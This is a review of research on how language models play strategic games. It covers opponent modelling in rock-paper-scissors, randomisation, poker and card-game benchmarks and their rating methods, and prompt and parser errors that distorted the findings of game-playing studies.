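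GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent. Its score rose by 0.057 points per round with each additional opponent level, while people's scores fell by 0.032 and those of DeepSeek's chat model fell by 0.233. Asking the DeepSeek model to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own halved its decline but didn't raise its overall score.

The models had an advantage over people in this comparison because their prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Still, GPT-5's scores show that it could exploit opponents that respond to its play.

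Sohail and colleagues also used the players' choices alone to estimate what level of reasoning each player expected from its opponent. GPT-5 usually seemed to play one level above its opponent, as it should. But 45% of the rounds gave no clear estimate, and no group, including GPT-5, showed a reliable link between adapting correctly and scoring higher. The scores are therefore better evidence of successful adaptation than of any particular depth of reasoning.

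*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) also studies play against fixed, exploitable programs. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves code, to search for short programs that predict each player's choices. The programs that predicted the strongest models' choices tracked the opponent in more detail than those that predicted people's choices.

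### Frequencies, rules and the next move

A model can match an opponent's overall move frequencies without reproducing how the opponent chooses its moves. Suppose one player chooses at random, playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while another copies its opponent's last move. If the copier's opponent plays rock half the time, the copier will too. Someone who recognises the copier can win every round after the first by choosing the move that beats their own previous one, but the best possible average gain against the random player is 0.25 points a round.

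In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name such a rule and apply it. Acting as observers, the models read between 100 and 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and had to identify each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen of these strategies used a fixed frequency for each move, and three responded to the opponent's last move.

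All seven models were less accurate on the responsive players, though for GPT-5 the difference could have been chance. Accuracy generally fell with longer histories. A simple statistical method, which picks the strategy that makes the observed moves most probable, was right every time, at every history length. The histories therefore contained enough evidence to identify the strategy, but the models failed to use it.

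Four of the models then had to continue a game for 1,000 rounds. In 282 cases a model had misidentified the strategy, yet in 41.8% of these its move frequencies were within 2 percentage points of the correct ones. An experimenter who checked only the frequencies would have counted those cases as successes.

In a long continuation, one mistake can lead to others, so the researchers also gave the models the true history and asked only for the next move. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

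| Model | Correct next move | Correct when it had identified the player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 52.5% | 66.7% |

Applying each rule takes only one step, such as copying the opponent's last move, but GPT-5 mini still got three in ten moves wrong after correctly naming the player. The two DeepSeek rows are for the same model, so written reasoning probably accounts for most of the difference between them. Even with reasoning, DeepSeek was less consistent when a rule depended on the last two rounds, although it still usually named the right player.

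### Staying unpredictable

Zheng and colleagues also had the models play each other in a version of rock-paper-scissors where beating scissors with rock is worth more than any other win. The equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, but the models played each move about equally often. This is weak evidence that they can't find or play the right mix, because they had to work out the exact payoffs from the results of each round. The prompt specified only that a win is worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss.

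The order of the models' moves is more informative than how often they chose each move. In 63 of 126 records of play, the next move had a statistically significant dependence on whether the model had just won, tied or lost. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six such records. An opponent who noticed this dependence could exploit it even if the model played each move with the optimal overall frequency.

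A language model can randomise because its software draws each word at random according to a set of probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable word, so a slight preference becomes a fixed choice. Written reasoning can have a similar effect, because once the text has argued for one action, the model is almost certain to choose it.

Foster's keyword search of Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning in the lopsided matching pennies game found mentions of the Nash equilibrium in 98.9% of replies and a mixed strategy in 91.0%, but a random device such as a coin in only 40.6%. It also found wording that Foster classes as "arbitrary" in 85.8%. In equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average, so it is reasonable to treat the choice as arbitrary in a single decision. But if the model resolves every such decision in the same way, an opponent who plays it repeatedly can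 predict its choice.

Sohail and colleagues' second game tests this over 150 rounds against an algorithm that learns. The model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and the algorithm plays an employer who can inspect or not. The employee wins a round by working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't. An employee who decides by coin toss wins half the rounds on average, whatever the employer does. The table shows the share of rounds won.

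| Player | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 44.8% |
| People | 54.5% | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, every model except GPT-5 did much worse than it would have by flipping a coin. DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, and the employer learned to inspect. The researchers ran GPT-5 at temperature 1 and the other models at temperature 0, so part of GPT-5's advantage may come from the difference in temperature.

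Asking for a prediction raised all three scores, which Sohail and colleagues attribute to more sophisticated reasoning. However, DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so these two models must have gained mostly by varying their choices. The behavioural model that best fitted Gemini's choices is one in which a player anticipates how its moves will influence the employer, yet Gemini still won fewer rounds than it would have by choosing at random.

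## How strong the play is against other players and against perfect play

A model that predicts its opponents and adapts to them should win more often, but results also depend on luck and on who the opponents are. Researchers measure strength from these results in several ways, and a model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the win rate, but it doesn't give credit for draws. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a program that never makes a mistake. Gemini won none but drew all 100, the best possible result against that opponent. When players bet chips, the win rate also doesn't reflect how much they win or lose. A player who wins 1 chip in each of nine hands and loses 10 in the tenth has a win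 rate of 90% but is down 1 chip overall.

Tournament organisers often turn wins into ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between strengths matter, so a rating means little outside the pool of players it came from, and the best player in a weak pool can have a high rating. Because each player has only one number, the formula also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

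For their GENSTRAT tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues rated models by average margin instead, because they had told the models to maximise chips. They assume that model i's lead over model j at the end of a deal, in chips, is α_i − α_j plus luck, where the ratings α add up to zero. These ratings also depend on which models are in the pool. Leaving out Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating from +0.16 to −0.06, although its results against the other models were the same. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to wins changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.77), because it gave higher ratings to those that often won by small margins.

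Regret per decision measures how much worse a move is than the best move, assuming perfect play afterward. It can reveal a mistake even in a game the player won, but researchers can calculate it only for games they can solve, and it covers only the positions the player reached. Rada and Lisý tested models on a version of Nim in which players take turns removing stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. Against a perfect opponent, GPT-5 mini made a correct move 99.3% of the time when the choice mattered. Against an opponent that moved at random, it lost 12 of 100 games. A random player rarely beats a good one unless the good one makes mistakes, so GPT-5 mini probably made mistakes in positions it never reached against the perfect opponent.

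The last score is the average result against an equilibrium opponent. In a zero-sum game where the players swap seats after each deal, the best anyone can expect against such an opponent is to break even. But a player who breaks even may still have exploitable habits, like the biased player in matching pennies.

### How GENSTRAT makes and selects its games

The GENSTRAT generator assembles card games from betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at cards. A random seed determines the deck, the size of the hands, the order of the phases and the conditions that lead from one phase to another. A program then plays 2,000 random deals of each game and rejects the game if any of these is true:

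- Players average more than ten moves each.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions hold less than 15% or more than 85% of the time.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
- The rules contain a branch that can never occur.

Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 of these one by one, each time adding the game least similar to those already picked. They then scored the 50 on five axes by simulating play between simple strategies, without language models.

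| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent |
| Information | How much a player who searches ahead gains by taking its own cards into account |
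| Precision | How much a small departure from the best action costs |

Temporal contingency does not measure planning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game consisting of one guess at a hidden coin would get the highest possible score, although the player has nothing to plan.

### The leaderboard

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from a better position. This produced 40,412 matches in 20,206 pairs.

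| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
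| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips counts as a margin of 6. The gap of 3.28 between the top and bottom models therefore means GPT-6 Astra would win about 1.6 chips per deal from Llama.

The order of the top four is uncertain. The September models met only three to five opponents each, and some of their results don't fit the ranking. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by an average margin of 0.44 despite having a lower rating. Six of the 47 pairings, including this one, went against the ranking, and all six could be due to chance. The broader division into strong, middling and weak models is much more certain, and it held whichever single game was removed.

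The ranking also carried over to other games. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strengths on ten newly generated games before anyone had played them, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. They then built three card games without betting, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The combined results from these six games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the original leaderboard, but only 0.72 with LMArena, a general chatbot ranking based on people's votes between answers. The tournament therefore seems to measure a skill that extends beyond poker but isn't just general ability.

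Models differed more in the harder games. The gap between the best and worst ratings was 3.3 over all fifty games and 5.6 over the eight hardest, an increase by a factor of 1.7. Part of this increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them lowers the factor to 1.35. The researchers also used the models' own results to define which games were hard, but choosing eight games by temporal contingency alone, without those results, still gave a gap of 5.2.

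### Play against the equilibrium

Ten of the models also played both seats against an equilibrium strategy in the 27 solved games. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. The five strongest broke even, but the 95% interval, from −0.24 to +0.28 chips per deal, is wide enough to include a real loss, so the regret of individual decisions is better evidence.

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated regret for 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions overall, and in at least 98.6% at each of three levels of game difficulty. For the strongest models as a group, the share of decisions with zero regret fell from 98% on the easiest third of games to 93% on the hardest third. For the weakest models, it fell from 89% to 69%.

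Many of these decisions were easy. In about 29,000 of them, at least one move outside the equilibrium strategy was as good as the moves in it. The games were also short, and GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.4 moves per tournament match. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record therefore comes mostly from the easier part of the benchmark.

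### Why predictable play can break even

The strongest models rarely randomise, even where the equilibrium does. A simple betting game shows why this costs them nothing against an equilibrium opponent.

Suppose the pot holds 2 chips. The first player's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the second player's hand is in between. The first player can bet 2 chips or check, which means not betting. If the first player bets, the second player can call or fold. In equilibrium, the first player bets every strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak ones, and the second player calls half of the bets.

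Against this opponent, a bluff wins the 2 chips in the pot half the time and loses 2 chips the other half, so it averages zero, the same as checking a weak hand. A strong hand wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and 4 if the opponent calls, or 3 on average. The first player therefore averages 1.5 chips per deal no matter how often it bluffs.

A first player who never bluffs or always bluffs loses half a chip per deal on average, but only against an opponent who notices the pattern and adapts. If the first player never bluffs, the second player can fold to every bet, which lowers the first player's average to 1 chip. If the first player always bluffs, the second player can always call, so strong hands earn 4 chips and weak hands lose 2, which also averages 1.

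Shadarevian and colleagues measured this loss for the models by giving each one the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play mixes actions. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points, yet a best-responding opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from its choices there. The figure was 0.06 for the strongest models on average and 0.13 for the weakest. The strong models probably lose little because they nearly always chose the action that is most frequent in equilibrium, while the weaker models settled on the rarer action more often. These figures assume perfect play everywhere else and cover only solved games, so a model's full exploitability could be much higher.

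Equilibrium play can also miss chances to profit from a weak opponent, or lose to one. In one three-card game, a player holding the jack should bluff nine times out of thirteen in equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra worked out this equilibrium and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. The best model overall has a rating of −0.95 in this game, although that rating is based on few opponents.

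### What knowing the opponent is worth

In the tournament, models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more, but such reasoning may have had little to offer. In the simulations behind the opponent-dependence axis, choosing the best action against a specific opponent, instead of the best action on average, gained almost nothing in any of the fifty games. However, the simulated opponents followed random strategies, and language models may have more consistent habits to exploit.

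A separate experiment suggests that they do, or at least that the programs they write do. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games as small programs. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B then played the same deals against these programs with and without a full description of the strategy in the prompt. The description raised their average margin by 0.72 chips per deal (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30).

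For five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program, so they scored play from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A description of the program's strategy raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71 to 1.01. Sampling error can push a score slightly above 1. Llama scored 0.53 with or without the description. The strong models could therefore exploit an opponent almost fully once they knew its strategy, but they had no chance to learn it in the tournament's single deals.

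### Failures in simple board games

Rada and Lisý conclude that language models are still unreliable in simple games. Their benchmark, PlyBench, builds on GTBench, which Jinhao Duan and colleagues introduced in 2024. GTBench includes games with and without chance and hidden information, and the models tested on it fell well short of perfect play even in tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. PlyBench uses the same three games, none of which has hidden information.

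The researchers also tested disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers can be arranged in a square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Another version presents the number game as a story about crossing a river of width 15 in three jumps. The table shows how often each model made an optimal move against a perfect opponent, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

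| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Number version | River story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |

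Rada and Lisý class the last three as frontier models. These models played Nim perfectly and made few mistakes in tic-tac-toe, though GLM-5.2 lost 9 of its 100 standard games.

Disguising the game usually made little difference, so Rada and Lisý argue that the models' mistakes come from reasoning during play, not faulty memory. That is reasonable for most of the models, but Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each did more than 20 percentage points worse with the river story. Most models also did better with numbers than with the ordinary board. The researchers suggest that the models knew the number square from training. Another possibility is that lines on a grid are hard to follow in text.

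The models did much worse at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many random continuations. They lost even though they moved first in half of the games and the first player can always win with perfect play. Ten games is a small sample, but it is enough to put each model's true win rate below about 28%.

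The models made an average of 10.3 moves before losing, while a perfectly played game lasts until move 41, or about 20 moves each. Rada and Lisý infer that the models fail as early as the opening. But short games don't show this, because a perfectly played game is long only when the losing side defends as well as possible, and a player who overlooks a single threat can lose at any point. Existing exact solvers for Connect Four could score each move and show where the mistakes began.

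### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of models explains part of the difference. Most of the mistakes in tic-tac-toe and Nim came from small models, and small or older models did badly in GENSTRAT too. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the best in GENSTRAT and still lost every game of Connect Four.

For these two models, the size of the game probably matters more. A typical GENSTRAT match takes a few moves, and several of the available moves are often equally good. In Connect Four, a player has to avoid serious mistakes for many moves in a row against an opponent that searches ahead. A model that plays each move correctly 98% of the time has a 94% chance of getting through three moves without a mistake, but only a 67% chance of getting through twenty. Its accuracy on each move would probably also be lower in Connect Four, where the consequences of a move are harder to see.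 The hardest GENSTRAT games might reveal the same weakness, but nobody has solved them.

PlyBench leaves out positions where every move is optimal, but GENSTRAT's zero-regret figures include them, so a score of 98% meets a stricter standard in PlyBench.

Prompts and settings could also contribute to weak play. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of optimal moves in tic-tac-toe from 75.8% to 92.2%, though the model wrote about five times as much text per move. The frontier models already played Connect Four at high reasoning effort, so a low setting can't explain their losses. The way the prompt presented the board might explain them, and Rada and Lisý can't rule this out because they disguised only tic-tac-toe and Nim.

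### Poker against a near-perfect program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has hidden cards, like GENSTRAT, but is a much larger game. Each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to their whole stack. Each model played 5,000 hands, without tools, against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The researchers work at the poker-training company that built the program.

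The score is in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The researchers adjusted the results for luck with AIVAT, a statistical method that gives the same precision from a tenth as many hands.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra-high effort) | −16 ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
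| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 (high effort) | −60 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random moves | −284.9 ± 30 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 did far better, though Provost and colleagues stress that it still falls well short of their program. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost to an earlier version of their program by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. By this measure, GPT-5.3, a general-purpose language model, was roughly as strong as a specialised champion from eight years before.

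Some of the models' losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own cards wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, and the mistake usually lasted for the rest of the hand.

The benchmark can't measure how much a model loses by being predictable, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponent. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. A human opponent could learn to fold whenever it re-raised. Provost and colleagues think this predictability makes the models highly exploitable, but they haven't measured how exploitable they are. Models lost little by being predictable in GENSTRAT's small games, but that is weak evidence about no-limit poker, which has many more betting decisions and much larger stakes.

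### Poker with a solver

A model that can call a poker solver doesn't need to calculate the equilibrium itself. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026), Lin, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to call a solver in two simpler forms of poker, Leduc hold'em (a miniature game) and limit hold'em (which has fixed bet sizes). The table shows how many chips each player won or lost over 100 games against programs that approximate an equilibrium.

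| Player | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −68.5 | −101 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a solver | −3 | −5 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver. Those losses could equally be bad luck, since a single game of limit hold'em can swing by up to 99 chips. The large improvement shows that a small model can learn to use a solver, but it isn't evidence of better strategic reasoning, because the solver recommends the moves.

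In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs that then played each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The benchmark tests programming skill as well as knowledge of the game.

### Public tournaments

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, run public contests between models in Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Elo ratings in chess in February 2026. They also led in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which villagers try to work out through conversation which players are werewolves. Newer models have since appeared, and Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The chess ratings come from games between language models, so they don't show how well the leaders would play against people or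 chess programs.

Game Arena also added two-player no-limit hold'em that month and held a knockout tournament. Knockouts are a poor way to rank poker players because a few lucky hands can decide a match. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat eight other chatbots in a five-day event, a result that calls for the same caution.

Longer contests reduce the effect of luck but don't always produce a clear winner. No model dominated Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another poker benchmark. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, and the researchers scored nine abilities separately, including how well the models sized their bets and used their position at the table. They argue that a single score hides differences in these abilities, because two models with the same number of chips may have earned them in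 different ways.

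## Errors that come from prompts, parsers and simulation design

An error at any step of the harness, from writing the prompt to storing the record for analysis, can look like a property of the model.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun documented the clearest case by correcting their own work. Their first release, in early 2026, covered 1,855 games between seven models. It reported that the models' bluffing converged to equilibrium and that Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, timed its defections strategically. The researchers then compared their records with the models' raw replies and withdrew both findings and several others.

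Many of the errors involved a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. In each of ten rounds, both players receive a private value from 1 to 6 and claim a number at least that high. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges the other's claim if it is at or above that number. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2. For example, a player with a 2 who claims 5 against an honest 4 earns 3 points if the bluff goes unchallenged, but loses 1 point overall if it is challenged.

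### The wording of the rules

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested two models on this game with three different prompts. The original prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, the formal one was written like an academic paper, and the minimal one gave little more than the payoffs. Each model played ten games with each prompt against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model bluffed when its value was 3 or less.

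| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In the main tournament, which used the original wording, GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of the five models with usable data, at a rate of 0.11. With either of the other wordings, GPT-4o-mini might have ranked near the three models that bluffed most, whose rates ranged from 0.63 to 0.73.

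Differences between the prompts other than the story may have held GPT-4o-mini back. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", with a worked example, and a model trained to be honest may avoid anything called bluffing. The other two prompts also displayed the range of legal claims every round, such as 2 to 6, which made the room for bluffing more obvious. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge both differences but have not tested them separately.

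Much older models also showed framing effects. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) combined four games with five social settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of company bosses and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played each combination 300 times. The setting affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the game did, while the game had the larger effect on GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

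GPT-4 always cooperated when the other player was a friend, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so expecting more cooperation from a friend can't justify cooperating when the goal is to maximise payoffs, as GPT-4's prompt specified.

In the other settings, GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and in snowdrift, where the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. It mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and in a game where cooperating is always best. Lorè and Heydari see this as a coarse sensitivity to the structure of the game, but a model that always chose the action that could earn the most points would have made the same choices. The largest payoff, 10 points, went to a lone defector in the first two games and to mutual cooperators in the other two.

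A prompt can also leave out the player's goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the players lost all their savings with a stated probability. When that probability was zero, contributing could only lose a player money, but four of the five models tested still contributed.

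In the basic prompt, the researchers called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target, but they didn't tell the models what they were trying to achieve. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones changed little. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced the pointless payments for most of them. Those models had apparently been pursuing a goal that the researchers hadn't given them, so their payments are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

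### The format of the persona and the history

Even the layout of a prompt can matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and varied one part of the prompt at a time. The same team extended the work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which supplies the figures below. They made three kinds of change:

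- The persona, a short description of a player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, appeared as prose, as a bullet list or as a table.
- The rules used standard terms, moral ones ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit"), or the language of risk.
- The history of play appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

The table shows by how many percentage points each change raised or lowered cooperation between two copies of the same model. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant. The last row gives the size of the largest difference between any two history formats.

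| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to bullets | −75.2 | −35.7 | −77.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2* | −36.0 | −14.3 | −7.7 |
| Rules: standard to moral | +19.3 | −9.0* | +0.8* | +2.2 |
| Rules: standard to risk | +4.7* | −7.5* | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| History: largest difference | 6.2 | 13.8* | 2.7* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when its persona was written as prose and 23.0% when it was written as a bullet list. The list also makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, while the prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence. But the table version of the persona contains nearly the same instruction as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of rounds with it, so the extra emphasis can't explain the drop by itself.

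Ye and colleagues also argue that interaction between models can amplify such effects. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also showed a larger effect when playing copies of themselves, but DeepSeek showed a smaller one.

Interaction may not be the only cause, because GPT-5.2 seems to have played differently in the two settings from the first move. Against a program that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose one. To gain that much, it must have defected in essentially every round with the table persona, including the first. With the same persona, it nearly always cooperated with a copy of itself. A player has no evidence about its opponent before the first move, so something else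 in the prompts probably differed.

The two audits also produced conflicting results. Both included a simulated social network of 100 agents and measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion. For GPT-5.2, the first audit found that this clustering increased when agents saw ten posts instead of five, but did not change significantly when agents were active more often. The second audit found the opposite on both counts. Each comparison used 30 runs per setting, so a single audit of this size may not reliably identify which design choices matter.

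### Replies that ran out of room

A model may return an empty reply if its token limit is too low. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which are words or word fragments. Reasoning models use some of these tokens for hidden reasoning before they write anything visible. Kimi K2 ran out so often that 1,274 of its 1,280 replies in Strategic Claim were empty, as were 1,101 of GPT-5 mini's.

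The parser reported no error. It recorded a fixed move instead, which depended on the game.

| Game | Move recorded for an empty reply | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1 and challenge any claim of 5 or more | 99.5% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half the private value | 88.8% |

In a fourth game, two players try to say the same word at the same time. When a reply broke off early, the parser picked up stray text, so "word" became the second most common recorded match. Across all models, 29.7% of recorded moves in Strategic Claim and 12.6% in the prisoner's dilemma were substitutions.

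A limit like this does the most harm to models that reason at the greatest length, which may be the ones a study of strategic reasoning most needs to measure. Lorè and Heydari set far tighter limits, cutting replies off at 50 tokens for the GPT models and 8 for LLaMa-2. They told the models to think step by step, but also to answer only with an action.

### How invented moves became findings

The substituted claim of 1 is never a bluff, so every empty reply lowered the recorded bluff rate. In the first two rounds of Strategic Claim, models that answered bluffed 57% of the time when their value was 3 or less, but 24% of the records for those values were substitutions, so the recorded rate was 43%. By the last two rounds, the rate among models that answered had fallen to 52% and the share of substitutions had risen to 33%. The recorded rate was therefore 34%, almost exactly what Pechon-Elkins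 and Chun then believed to be the equilibrium. More than half of this apparent convergence came from the growing share of empty replies.

Kimi K2's "strategic defection" had the same cause. Its recorded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% to 5% over the game as the harness entered more defections for it. These defections scored well because the other models kept cooperating. Among real replies from all the models, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%.

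The invented moves also distorted the ratings of models that had answered every time. In Strategic Claim, an opponent who always claims 1 loses the comparison to anyone who claims 2 or more, and wins over such opponents raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, losses to a player that automatically defected lowered their ratings by 116 to 144 points. When only valid moves were counted, the gap between the best and worst ratings in Strategic Claim shrank from 626 points to 136, mainly because the two lowest-rated players, Kimi K2 and GPT-5 mini, no longer had a rating.

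In the auction, the parser entered a bid of half the player's value when Kimi K2 gave no answer, which made the missing answers look like perfect bids. Two players receive private values between 0 and 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the other player bids half their value, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50, so a player with value v earns (v − b) × b/50 on average. This is greatest at b = v/2, so bidding half is the equilibrium.

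### A benchmark for a different game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had also calculated the wrong equilibrium. Their target of 0.340 came from payoffs that the program never used, including a rule that awarded players the value they claimed. When they solved the game the models had played, they found an equilibrium in which a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest.

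This can be checked by hand. A claim of 6 is a bluff with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and honest with probability 1/6, so a third of claims of 6 are bluffs. Challenging one earns 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0 on average, so the other player is indifferent between challenging and not challenging. The same holds for claims of 3, 4 and 5.

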